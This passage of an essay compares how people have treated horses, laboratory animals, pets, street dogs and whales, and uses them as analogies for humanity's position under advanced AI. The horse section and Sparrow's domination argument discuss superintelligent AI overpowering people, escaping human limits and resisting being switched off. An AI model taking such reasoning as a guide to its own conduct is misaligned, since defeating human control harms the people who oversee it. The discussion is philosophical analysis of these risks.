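Laws against cruelty to horses came long before engines replaced them. Britain's Martin's Act of 1822 made it an offense to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep "wantonly and cruelly", but did not cover dogs or cats. In 1866 Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) in New York. Its agents could enforce a new state law against cruelty, and they stopped drivers who whipped lame horses or overloaded streetcars.

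People passed cruelty laws while cities still depended on horses, and the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900. But the laws required little of owners, who could still work their horses hard and had their own reasons to keep them fit. The laws also did not protect horses from being replaced, since a farmer could stop breeding them without breaking any cruelty law.

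### Horses as company and sport

Most American horses now provide recreation, sport or company. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) estimates that about 3% of the horses in Maryland households do traditional work, such as farming. Nearly half are kept for recreation, and most of the rest race or compete. Nationally, 33% of the horse owners in its survey had household incomes of at least $150,000, compared with 19% of all households.

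The change favored some kinds of horse over others. Thoroughbreds, which are bred mainly for racing, went from about 2,000 registered foals a year in the 1920s to more than 50,000 by the late 1980s. Mule numbers fell. Around 1931 American farms needed 300,000 mule foals a year to keep numbers steady, but in 2022 they had fewer than 260,000 mules, burros and donkeys altogether.

Recreational demand for horses can also fall. New registrations across eleven breeds dropped by 55% between 2001 and 2022, falling steeply around the Great Recession. The American Horse Council estimated that there were 9.2 million horses in 2003 and 6.65 million in its 2023 study, though its methods changed in between.

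### Disputes over slaughter and wild herds

Many Americans who eat pork object to eating horses. In a 2021 poll that the ASPCA cites in *Support the Save America's Forgotten Equines (SAFE) Act*, 83% of voters opposed slaughtering horses for human food. The last three American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007, after courts upheld laws against them in Texas and Illinois. Congress has also barred federal spending on the inspections such plants would need nearly every year since 2005.

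Dealers can still export horses for slaughter, and the ASPCA estimates that about 25,000 went to Mexico and Canada in 2025. In May 2026 a House committee voted 34–30 for a transport bill that would stop this, according to the ASPCA's *Animal Welfare Groups Celebrate Committee Passage of the Van Drew-Titus Amendment* (2026). *Anti-Horse Slaughter Legislation*, a law article against such bans, argues that they hurt the horse industry and leave rescue groups with more horses than they can manage. Someone may have to pay to feed an unwanted horse for many years.

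The government also has this problem with wild horses, which descend from escaped or released domestic ones. Until the 1960s people could catch them for pet food or shoot them to save grass for cattle. In 1971 Congress protected the herds on federal land. Without predators the herds can double in five years, so the Bureau of Land Management, which manages most of them, removes the surplus and offers it for adoption. In March 2006, according to Kilby, about 32,000 wild horses and burros roamed the western ranges, 4,000 above the target, and another 26,000 lived in holding facilities. Keeping the captured animals took about half of the program's 2005 budget of $39.6 million. In the 2020s the bureau has counted more than twice as many animals on the range as in 2006.

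This is care as defined earlier, because the public pays to keep animals that give it almost nothing. But that care isn't secure. ASPCA's *2026 Should Be the Year Congress Ends the Export of American Horses* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation that August, which found that thousands of wild horses and burros were probably reaching slaughter despite a law meant to prevent it.

### What horses suggest about human workers

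In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of humans in production was "bound to diminish in the same way that the role of horses" had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote him in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) and point out that the number of horses kept growing in the nineteenth century even as railroads replaced the stagecoach. Someone in 1900 could have wrongly concluded from this that new machines would always create more work for horses.

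In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained that carriages and plows made a horse's work more valuable, while cars and tractors did the work without the horse. The same could happen to people if AI stops helping workers and starts doing whole jobs. The long record of new jobs replacing old ones therefore doesn't prove that new jobs will keep appearing. Economists reply that there may always be work worth giving to people at some wage. But horses also got cheaper. Their low price and cheap feed helped them compete with tractors for a while, until a grown horse was worth less than it cost to raise.

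In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares argue that a few of the remaining horses were still useful and the rest survived because people liked them. They think even fewer would be left if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. They argue that people would likewise survive beside a superintelligent AI only if they were useful to it or it cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out usefulness because the AI could put the matter and energy that people use to better purposes, and they think an AI built in a race is unlikely to care.

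The history of horses supports part of this. Many mules had worked on farms, but few people keep them for pleasure, and their numbers fell while Thoroughbreds multiplied. But horses that people like are often useful too, since racing is a business. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the collapse came with a "massive upsurge in death", but in the 1920s the main cause was that too few foals were born. Owners decided how many foals to breed, so falling demand for horses soon meant fewer horses. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so if their work lost its value, the first effect would be poverty among people already alive, which is arguably worse than a foal never being born.

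A third way to survive is to be left alone. Wild horses lived on the range for centuries with little help, and people killed them mostly for their meat or to free up the grass. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligent AI would eventually want everything people need.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people can avoid the fate of horses because they can own capital, vote and revolt. If robots did most of the work, their human owners would still receive the income, and voters could share it out. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend, $1,884 each in 2014, from a fund built on oil revenue. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expect people to keep paying for human company, such as that of coaches, teachers and counselors. They admit that ownership is a weak protection for most people, because the poorer half of a society generally owns about 5% of its wealth or less.

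This is a good answer to Leontief, because in his version the stronger party is other people, who own the machines but live under the same laws as the workers they replace. It is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. Property and votes protect people only while courts, police and armies uphold them, and an AI that controlled those institutions could ignore both. Revolt would also be harder if machines did the fighting. In both versions, it matters that people, unlike horses, can still decide which machines to build before any become that strong.

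Horses were extremely useful until engines could do their work, and competition pushed farmers to switch. They had strong emotional appeal throughout, and human advocates from the early nineteenth century, but their number still fell by nearly nine-tenths because machines could replace them. Emotional appeal mostly determined which horses remained, and as horses stopped working, more owners kept them because they cared about them.

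## How the law divides laboratory animals by species

Horses also appear in the first national law on animal experiments, Britain's *Cruelty to Animals Act, 1876*. To do a painful experiment on a dog or cat without anesthetic, a scientist needed a certificate stating that no other kind of animal would do. Any painful experiment on a horse, donkey or mule needed a similar certificate, but the clause did not cover monkeys.

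A species threshold is the dividing line between the species a law protects and those it leaves out. Modern research laws have several, and they fall in different places.

| | US Animal Welfare Act | US rules for federally funded work | EU directive of 2010 | UK Act of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats and mice bred for research | Left out | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fish and frogs | Left out | Covered | Covered | Covered |
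| Octopuses and squid | Left out | Left out | Covered | Covered |
| Dogs and cats | Covered | Covered | Covered, strays almost barred | Only if no other available animal will do |
| Monkeys | Covered | Covered | Only for certain purposes, and if no other species will do | Same as the EU |
| Great apes | Covered | Covered | Barred, with two exceptions | Barred |

The Humane Research Trust, a British charity, points out that the British Act regulates rather than forbids experiments on the animals it calls "protected".

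### Why American law leaves out rats and mice

Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, after magazines reported that dealers were stealing pet dogs and selling them to laboratories. The act covered dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. In 1970, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determined was being used for research, for exhibition or as a pet. Laboratories were already using rats and mice in huge numbers, but the USDA excluded them, along with birds, by regulation.

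A notice in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, described a petition to end this exclusion. Leary (2017), writing for the American Anti-Vivisection Society, reports that the USDA settled with the campaigners and agreed to start writing rules for all three groups. The National Association for Biomedical Research, which lobbies for universities and drug companies, asked a court to throw out the settlement and lost in September 2001. In Congress, Senator Jesse Helms argued that a mouse was better off in a clean laboratory than inside a snake, and he got the exclusion the research lobby wanted into the farm bill that became law in May 2002.

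Cost was also part of the argument. In the same law, Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, what it would cost laboratories to give rats, mice and birds equal protection, and how much more money the USDA would need to maintain the quality of its inspections of other species. Congress therefore excluded these animals before it had the figures.

This line is hard to explain by biology, since the Act counts hamsters, but not laboratory mice, as animals. Carbone (2021), in *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories*, notes that the Act would cover a mouse caught in the wild, but not the young she bore in the laboratory.

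Laboratories with federal grants must also follow a policy that covers all live vertebrates. A committee at each institution has to approve experiments in advance. Institutions mostly monitor their own compliance with this policy, while government vets enforce the Animal Welfare Act by making unannounced visits and publishing what they find. A company that uses only rats and mice and takes no federal money can be covered by neither.

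### How many animals the Act leaves out

American laboratories reported using 780,070 mammals covered by the Act in 2017–18. Nobody keeps a national count of rats and mice, so Carbone, a laboratory animal vet, estimated the number. He requested figures from the 30 institutions that received the most research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and 16 supplied them. Together they used about 5.56 million rats and mice and 39,024 covered mammals, a ratio of about 142 to one. Applying that ratio to the national total of covered mammals gives roughly 111 million rats and mice a year.

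The estimate is very sensitive to small differences in the share of mammals that are rats and mice. That share was 99.3% at the 16 institutions. If it were 99.6% nationally, the estimate would rise to 195 million. The low end of Carbone's range is about 21 million.

Other methods give much lower numbers. Taylor and Rego Alvarez put the American total for 2015 at 14.6 million animals. Germany counts its laboratory rodents, and applying its ratio of rodents to other mammals gives about 11 million for the United States. Carbone finds this implausible, because the 16 institutions would then have half the country's laboratory rats and mice but only 5% of its covered mammals.

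His own sample probably errs in the other direction, because it consists of large research institutions, which use mostly mice, while companies that test drugs for safety use more dogs, monkeys and rabbits. In Germany, rats and mice made up 97.9% of the animals in basic research but only 76.3% in regulatory testing and routine production. The 780,070 covered mammals include those used by companies, so multiplying all of them by the ratio from his sample is likely to overcount rats and mice. Carbone also acknowledges that his figures include mice that laboratories bred and killed without using in an experiment.

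Research funding allows a rough check, because the 16 institutions received about 22% of NIH's research money. If other grant holders used rats and mice at the same rate per dollar, NIH-funded laboratories would use about 25 million a year, and companies and government laboratories would add to that. The true number is probably in the tens of millions. Even if it were 11 million, the Act would exclude more than nine in ten of the mammals in American laboratories.

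### Octopuses, monkeys and dogs in European law

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) explains why the law treats some animals differently from others. Besides vertebrates, the directive covers cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress. It covers fetal mammals in the last third of their development for a similar reason. It treats monkeys separately because they are genetically close to humans, they have highly developed social skills, and the public worries most about them. It allows families to adopt dogs and cats after experiments because the public cares what happens to them.

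Britain began protecting one species of octopus, the common octopus, in 1993. In 2005 a panel of the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the research on invertebrates and recommended protecting cephalopods, crabs and lobsters, citing their nervous systems and ability to learn, among other things. The directive included cephalopods but not crabs and lobsters.

Better evidence came after the law, in 2021, when the biologist Robyn Crook let octopuses explore a box of chambers with different patterns on the walls. She then injected some of them with acetic acid and kept them in the chamber they had liked best. They later avoided it, while octopuses injected with salt water did not. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anesthetic. The octopuses had linked a place to an experience and acted on it afterward, which a reflex to pull away from acid would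 not explain. This is quite strong evidence of pain, though no experiment can show directly what an octopus feels.

The directive allows experiments on monkeys only for basic research, for preserving the species, or for work on serious human illness, and only if no other species would do. It bars experiments on great apes except, according to a European Parliament summary, for research essential to the apes' survival as a species or in an unexpected outbreak of a dangerous human disease.

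Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* has similar rules for monkeys and bars experiments on great apes without exception. It also keeps much of the Victorian preference for pets and horses. The government may license a project on dogs, cats or horses only if the research needs those species or scientists can't practicably obtain other suitable animals. For monkeys, the purpose of the research must also be on an approved list.

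### How American chimpanzee research ended

No American law bans experiments on chimpanzees, but invasive research on them has largely stopped. In the 1980s NIH paid to breed chimpanzees for AIDS research, but those infected with HIV rarely became ill, and NIH stopped the breeding in 1995. A chimpanzee can live for 50 years, so laboratories faced decades of bills for animals they hardly used. In 2000 Congress set up a system of sanctuaries for them.

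In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government, concluded that most research on chimpanzees was unnecessary because scientists had other methods. NIH announced in 2013 that it would retire all but about 50 of its chimpanzees. Two years later the Fish and Wildlife Service classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, which meant that invasive experiments needed a permit, and NIH decided to retire the last 50 as well.

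The public still pays to care for the retired chimpanzees. But campaigners had opposed experiments on chimpanzees for decades, and they won soon after scientists stopped needing most of those experiments. People also sympathize with monkeys, but many scientists still consider them necessary for research, and American laboratories use tens of thousands a year.

### Moves away from animal tests since 2025

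Until 2022, American law required companies to test new drugs on animals before giving them to people. A law passed that year allowed other methods, such as computer models and organs-on-chips, small devices lined with human cells. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. The agency began with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body.

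The agency's main argument is that animal tests are poor predictors of how drugs will work in people. RTTNews' *FDA Achieves Goals In Reducing Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026) reports the agency's claim that over 90% of drugs that pass animal studies are never approved. That figure leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped before any person took them, so it doesn't show that the tests are worthless. It also doesn't show that the new methods would do better.

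Christensen (2026) reports in *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam* that in March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using alternatives to animal testing, and that NIH announced $150 million to develop them. The same week, the FDA posted a picture of a big-eyed macaque behind bars and said that testing some drugs takes 144 monkeys on average. Christensen also cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of Americans found animal testing morally acceptable, down from 65% in 2001.

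On September 21, 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule doesn't prohibit any animal study, and the agency said it would withdraw the rule and start a slower process if it received significant objections. Congress was working on a bill that would order a similar update. Fierce Biotech's *House passes bill directing FDA to update animal testing rules* reports that the House passed the bill in July, after the Senate had passed a nearly identical version in December 2025, and that the Senate still had to approve the House text. At the end of September, the campaign group Species Unite (2026) still described the bill as close to passage.

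In Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing*, the legal scholar Sara Gerke calls the FDA's three-to-five-year goal "likely overly optimistic" because no studies have shown that the new methods work at least as well as animal tests. She suggests that companies could run both kinds of test side by side until they have enough data to compare them.

Britain's own strategy, published in November 2025, aims to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026 and to stop testing the strength of Botox on mice by 2027. It also aims to cut certain drug studies on dogs and monkeys by at least 35% by 2030. These targets partly follow the old species thresholds, since one singles out dogs and monkeys even though British laboratories use far more mice and fish.

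### One mouse under three sets of rules

If an American company breeds a mouse for laboratories and sells her to a firm with no federal funding, the Animal Welfare Act places no limit on what the firm's researchers do to her. If a university with federal grants buys her instead, a committee has to approve the experiment first, and the researchers have to justify withholding pain relief.

An employee then takes the mouse home as a pet. State cruelty law now generally forbids the owner to torture or starve her. The Animal Welfare Act covers animals used as pets, but it regulates dealers, not owners, and exempts most pet shops. It still excludes this mouse because she was bred for research.

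One night she escapes and nests behind the kitchen wall, and her owner comes to regard her as a pest. The owner may kill her with a snap trap, a glue trap or a poison that causes fatal internal bleeding over several days. Cruelty laws rarely prevent ordinary pest control.

British law protects a mouse better in a laboratory than in a house where she is a pest. A researcher needs a personal license, a project license and a licensed workplace before doing anything that might cause her at least as much pain as a needle inserted by a skilled vet. Working without them is punishable by up to two years in prison. The owner of a pet mouse has a legal duty to meet her needs. A householder may use snap traps, but since 2024 using a glue trap without a license has been an offense in England.

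In 1988 the psychologist Harold Herzog described the mice in his university's research building. Thousands were kept in laboratories, and the staff caught loose ones on sticky traps. Most of the loose mice had escaped from the laboratories. Herzog pointed out that a scientist who wanted to glue mice to cardboard for an experiment would have needed the animal care committee's permission, and he doubted that the committee would have given it.

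### What the lines follow

A mouse can feel the same pain whether she is a laboratory animal, a pet or a pest, so the differences between these rules mostly reflect what people want from her. The reasons for treating species differently are more varied. Capacity to suffer explains why European law covers octopuses and older mammal fetuses, but not why American law covers hamsters and excludes mice.

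Likeness to humans explains the rules for apes and monkeys fairly well, but not the preference for dogs and horses, because mice and rats are more closely related to humans than either. Public affection explains that preference better. British law has favoured dogs and horses since 1876, when it gave monkeys no special clause. The American exclusion reflects numbers and cost, since it leaves out the animals that laboratories use most.

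The exclusion has a practical defense. A law needs a boundary that an inspector can check, and it is much easier to tell a rabbit from a rat than to measure how much each can suffer. Carbone notes that the USDA may think it lacks the resources to cover laboratories it has never visited and tens of millions more animals. Inspectors with more to cover might then do less for the dogs and monkeys the law already protects. A law that covered every species might also never have passed.

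This defense justifies having a threshold, but not necessarily the American one. European countries count their laboratory mice and license the experiments on them, and their scientists still do a great deal of research. A threshold can also influence which animals scientists choose. Carbone suspects some American researchers know that using covered species brings inspections they would rather avoid, though he has no data on how much this matters. The number of covered animals appears to be falling slowly, while the number of rats and mice is probably rising.

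Laboratory animals are useful because they are so hard to replace, and most are still exploited, even where the law limits how much they suffer. Dogs, cats, horses and monkeys got extra legal protection because people care about them and campaign for them, while mice were left out of the main American law because of the cost of protecting them. Chimpanzees also had public sympathy and advocates for decades, but they moved from exploitation to care only once scientists could manage without them.

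## Dogs and cats under care and total control

Retired laboratory chimpanzees get public care although they give people almost nothing back. Dogs and cats get far more care, but their owners want something in return, mostly company. The American Pet Products Association, a trade body, estimates that Americans spent about $152 billion on pets in 2024, including $66 billion on food and treats and $40 billion on vets. Many owners keep paying when a pet is old, ill and no longer much fun, which meets the test for care set out earlier.

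The law also protects pets. Since 2014 every American state has treated some forms of cruelty to animals as a felony. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when some people refused to leave their homes without their animals, Congress required disaster plans to take account of pets. Many owners grieve deeply when a pet dies. The psychologist Philip Hyland surveyed 975 British adults and found that about 7.5% of those who had lost a pet met the criteria for prolonged grief disorder, about the same share as among those who had lost a close friend.

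### What owners and breeders decide

Owners decide when a pet eats, when it goes out, which animals it meets and whether it ever mates. American vets neuter most pet dogs and cats, which prevents unwanted litters and some diseases. Norwegian vets rarely neuter a healthy dog, because the law there requires a reason, so the American habit is partly custom and convenience. Many American cats never go outdoors. This keeps them safe from cars and stops them from killing birds, but leaves them little to do.

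Breeders decide the shape of the animal's body. Bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs have very short skulls, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match and can block the airway. Affected dogs snore, tire quickly and may collapse in warm weather, and some need surgery. In 2015 Rowena Packer and her colleagues measured dogs' heads and found this condition only in dogs whose muzzle was less than half as long as the rest of the skull. The risk rose steeply as the muzzle got shorter.

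Dan O'Neill and his colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College in London compared the vet records of 2,662 English bulldogs with those of about 22,000 other dogs. The bulldogs had twice the odds of having at least one disorder in a year, and 19 times the odds of the airway condition. Only 9.7% were over eight years old, compared with 25.4% of the other dogs. This gap exaggerates how early bulldogs die, because a breed growing in popularity has many young dogs. But a 2024 study of nearly 585,000 British dogs found a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French bulldogs and 12.5 for all dogs.

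Owners of these dogs are very fond of them. When Packer's team surveyed over 2,000 owners of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs, 93% said they would choose the same breed again. In an earlier survey, 58% of the owners whose dogs had clear signs of breathing trouble said their dog had no breathing problem. The dogs' flat faces and large eyes make them look a little like babies, which is probably much of their appeal. This appeal gives breeders a reason to keep producing dogs that struggle to breathe. The Netherlands now forbids breeding from dogs with very short muzzles, and EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on rules against breeding for extreme features that damage health.

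### Giving a pet up

An owner can also end the relationship. ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics* reports that 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters and rescues in 2025, and owners had surrendered 30% of them. Shelters found homes for 4.2 million animals and killed about 597,000. A wider count in ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) gives 757,000 "non-live outcomes".

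Best Friends Animal Society's *2025 National Shelter Data Report* puts the number killed at only 396,000 because it counts just the animals that shelters would have had to save for every shelter to reach a 90% save rate. The society also estimates that nearly 4.7 million animals entered shelters and nearly 4 million were saved, which leaves about 800,000, close to the ASPCA's wider count. By the society's narrower measure, the number of cats killed fell from 683,000 in 2016 to 187,000 in 2025. In the early 1970s, estimates of the number of dogs and cats killed were usually well over 10 million a year.

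Owners can also ask for a pet to be killed. San Diego Humane Society's *Asilomar Accord Statistics* (2025) lists 3,529 animals brought in for this reason in one year, nearly a tenth of all arrivals, and classes every one as unhealthy or untreatable. Owners there seem to have asked mainly to end suffering. Private vets publish no such figures, though, and in most of the United States an owner may have a healthy dog killed if a vet agrees. German law requires a reasonable cause for killing an animal.

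### Street dogs in India and Turkey

Most of the world's dogs roam freely, and many have no owner. Manabi Paul and her colleagues followed 364 puppies born on the streets of West Bengal, India. Fewer than one in five lived to seven months, and people contributed to about 63% of the deaths. British pets live far longer, although their lifespan figures probably miss many deaths among very young puppies.

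Since 2001, India's policy has been to catch street dogs, sterilize and vaccinate them, and put them back where they came from. Cities have done this too slowly to keep up. Researchers who surveyed Indian households estimated that rabies, which people catch mostly from dogs, kills about 5,700 people there a year.

India's Supreme Court took up the problem of stray dogs on its own initiative in July 2025, after reports of attacks on children. Business Standard's *SC refuses to change verdict on stray dog removal from public institutions* reports that on August 11 two judges ordered the authorities in the Delhi region to move all street dogs into shelters permanently. Animal welfare groups protested, and eleven days later a larger bench found the order "unworkable" and let sterilized, vaccinated dogs go back to their streets. In November the court ordered every state to remove dogs from schools,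 hospitals and stations.

In May 2026 the court refused to relax that order. It also allowed the authorities to kill rabid, incurably ill or demonstrably dangerous dogs after a vet has assessed them, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court stays firm on stray dogs curbs in public places*. The judges asked whether people who feed street dogs would accept legal liability for bites. The Indian Express' *Will dog lovers take responsibility for bites?* reports that they let a law university in Hyderabad keep sterilized dogs on campus only if its animal law center accepted that liability. This treats the dogs' defenders somewhat like owners. Enforcement is still patchy. In October, Thapliyal (2026), in *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*, reported that the Delhi High Court had complained that officials were apparently not following the directions strictly.

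Turkey also used to neuter street dogs and return them, and in many neighborhoods residents looked after them. But packs sometimes attacked people, and in July 2024 parliament required municipalities to catch the dogs and hold them in shelters until someone adopts them. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's interior minister vows to put all stray dogs in shelters* explains that municipalities may kill dogs they judge to be dangerous, terminally ill or unfit for adoption. The government then estimated there were about 4 million street dogs, and shelters had room for 105,000. It has since cut its estimate to about 1.25 million.

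Nobody outside the government can tell what happened to many of these dogs. bianet's *Türkiye, "Dünya Hayvanları Koruma Günü"ne hayvanları sokaklardan kaldırarak girdi* gives the agriculture ministry's figures for February 2026. Municipalities had collected 452,587 dogs, of which 58,802 had found homes and about 244,000 were in shelters or fenced "natural living areas". That leaves 149,785 dogs unaccounted for. An opposition member of parliament assumed they were dead, but bianet points out that the figures may come from different dates and may leave out transfers. The ministry has not published a national death count. Two months later the interior ministry claimed to have collected 78% of the dogs, which would be about 975,000, more than twice the agriculture ministry's total.

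In October Turkey's interior minister declared the roundup finished, according to Radio Azattyk's *В Турции заявили о завершении отлова бездомных животных по всей стране*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Umstrittenes Gesetz* gives the most recent capacity figure, 459,000 shelter places in April, and reports 97,000 adoptions. If there were 1.25 million dogs and the municipalities caught nearly all of them, roughly 700,000 had neither a new home nor a shelter place. Shelters may have expanded since April, and the 1.25 million estimate may be wrong, but these figures give good reason to suspect that a very large number of dogs have died.

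### The end of dog meat in South Korea

South Koreans traditionally ate dog stew on the hottest days of summer, and people in the trade distinguished dogs raised for meat from dogs kept as pets. Few people still ate dog by the time parliament banned the trade in January 2024. The Straits Times' *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026) cites a survey from just before the vote in which nearly 95% of people had not eaten dog in the past year and more than 80% supported a ban. Restaurants could serve other dishes, such as black goat stew, and more than a quarter of households now keep a pet. The ban on breeding, killing and selling dogs for meat takes full effect on February 7, 2027.

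Dog meat farms are closing faster than the government expected. Ko (2026) reports in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* that 198 of the 1,537 farms registered in 2024 were still open on September 21, 2026. The number of dogs on farms fell from 468,000 to about 7,600.

Very few of those dogs became pets. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As dog meat ban nears in Korea, canines still require rescue* gives government figures for 393,857 dogs on farms that have closed. About 97% were "shipped out", which mostly means that farmers sold them for slaughter. Families adopted 623, and public shelters took 498. Officials could not seize the dogs because they are private property in Korean law. A farmer had to clear the site of animals to collect closure payments of up to 600,000 won (about $424) a dog, and selling them was the quickest way to do that. Korean law also classes large mixed-breed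 dogs as dangerous, which makes them harder to adopt.

The ban will keep future dogs out of small wire cages, largely because breeders will stop producing them, as American horse breeders did when tractors arrived. It did little for most of the dogs already alive. A dog's fate depended mostly on what people wanted from it, as it does for mice in laboratories, homes and kitchen walls.

### Affection and dominance

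In *Dominance and Affection* (1984), the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan called affection "dominance with a human face". He wrote that power without affection produces a victim, while power combined with affection produces a pet. Besides dogs, his examples include trees that gardeners stunt to make bonsai, goldfish that breeders gave bulging eyes, and dwarfs whom European courts kept for amusement. In each case people took pleasure in those they had reshaped or kept, and were often fond of them.

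Flat-faced breeds fit Tuan's account very well. An owner who gives up holidays to nurse a sick cat fits it less well, since the owner gains no control. Tuan's point is best read as a warning that affection doesn't by itself limit what people do to an animal, and may even encourage some of it.

The Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose limits on an owner's control that would not depend on the owner's feelings. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that people brought domestic animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, and therefore owe them membership. They would make these animals citizens, and treat wild animals more like foreign nations. Citizenship would give a dog the right to live in the community, a claim to have its interests counted in public decisions, and some say in its own life. They model this on the citizenship of people with severe intellectual disabilities,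 whose trusted companions learn to recognize what they want and help bring it about.

This would require the public to guarantee medical care, and it would forbid eating domestic animals or breeding them for features that harm them. Restrictions such as neutering would need a reason that took the animal's own interests into account. The legal scholar Gary Francione goes further and thinks people should care for the pets that exist but breed no more, because an animal so dependent on humans can never be safe from them. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that everyone depends on others for part of their life, and that dependence is not wrong in itself.

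A difficulty for their proposal is that a dog's owner is usually the person best placed to interpret its wishes, but may have reasons not to notice some of them. The owners who saw no breathing problem in their wheezing dogs show how much an owner can miss. Courts and inspectors could correct some mistakes, but they would be human too, and the dog couldn't appeal their decisions.

### Sparrow's argument from domination

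How well pets live is a separate question from whether people should accept a pet's position. On the evidence above, a dog or cat whose owner keeps it usually has food, medicine and company for ten years or more, and lives far better than most street dogs or farmed dogs. The clearest exceptions are animals with harmful body shapes and animals whose owners give them up. But good treatment would not make the position acceptable for people, according to Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who took up Minsky's remark about pets. His argument uses the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit and runs as follows:

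1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them.
2. Someone under domination is unfree even if the interference never comes. A slave with a kind master is still a slave.
3. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively challenge it. Citizens can challenge a government, and as a last resort they can overthrow it.
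4. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
5. Even a benevolent superintelligent AI could therefore interfere at will, and people living under it would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that making the AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that people should reconsider building one. He expects people to behave like pets in another way, by trying to please the AI in case it turned against them. He takes the fourth step of his argument from writers who worry about superintelligence. The argument would fail if people could reliably switch the AI off.

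One reply is that welfare matters more than freedom from domination. If a benevolent AI cured most diseases and ended poverty, many people might think that a fair exchange for their freedom. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that this would be a loss. The reply seems right for a dog, which probably has no idea that its owner could have it killed, and suffers only from what the owner actually does. People would know that the AI had this power over them, and might find it hard to plan their lives.

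The treatment of street dogs also gives people who care only about welfare a reason to worry about domination. Turkish dogs that neighbors had fed for years were removed from the streets when the government changed its mind, and neither the dogs nor the neighbors could stop it. Good treatment that depends on the stronger party's wishes can end when those wishes change. This is a weaker argument against living under an AI whose goals would never change, but people would need to be very sure of that.

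Critics can also point out that people already live under powers they can't resist. No individual can defeat the police, and people in countries without nuclear weapons can do little to stop a nuclear power from destroying them. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible, because the people who uphold anyone's protections could always act together to withdraw them. If he is right, an AI can't take that freedom away, because nobody has ever had it.

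Sparrow's answer about governments is that citizens can resist together even when each is powerless alone. Some populations have not managed this, and he would presumably call them unfree. The best response to Simpson is that domination comes in degrees. Millions of people would have to agree before they could strip a minority of its rights, and some would refuse, while a single AI could do so alone. Simpson's objection therefore weakens the claim that people would go from free to unfree, but not the claim that they would be much less free than citizens of a working democracy.

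The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that cannot want to interfere against people's interests. He admits that this pushes ordinary ideas about freedom to their limits. He mainly answers that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. Yet Pettit requires a capacity to interfere that is more or less ready to use, and an AI that can never form the wish arguably doesn't have one. Sparrow partly accepts this, writing that human freedom would survive only if the AI could not act against people's interests, presumably because of how its makers designed it.

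He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and that something with its desires fixed in advance would count as an agent. The second doubt is weak, because many parents could not bring themselves to hurt their child, and we don't think them less intelligent or less free for it. A stronger objection is that somebody has to choose the AI's fixed desires. If its makers got people's interests slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake later. Even if they chose well, everyone else would have been in the makers' power when they chose.

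Sparrow's argument therefore works against a kind AI that could stop being kind, if people couldn't stop it from acting. It doesn't work against an AI that could never turn on people, although no one knows how to build one. It also doesn't show that life under a kind AI would be miserable.

Dogs and cats had the strongest emotional appeal of the animals covered so far, were useful mainly as company, and had many human advocates. As pets they mostly received care, although breeders harmed some of them to produce the looks buyers wanted. Dogs did worse where they had no owner and bit people or spread rabies, or where farmers raised them for meat. South Korea's dog meat trade collapsed once more people kept dogs as pets and few still wanted the meat. In Turkey, the government removed stray dogs that many residents had cared for.

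## How whales went from quarry to protected animals

Whales gained legal protection when the whaling industry was already shrinking, much as South Korea banned dog meat after most people had stopped eating it. Economists and historians still disagree about how much of that protection came from human sympathy and how much from falling profits.

For centuries people hunted whales mainly for oil, which lit lamps and greased machines. Whalers in rowing boats could catch only the slower species, because blue and fin whales swam too fast and usually sank when they died. In the 1860s the Norwegian Svend Foyn developed a steam-powered boat with a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon on a line. From the 1920s, factory ships could haul a whale up a ramp in the stern and boil it down at sea, so fleets no longer needed a harbor near Antarctica. Chemists had meanwhile learned to harden whale oil into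 a fat for soap and margarine.

### The twentieth-century catch

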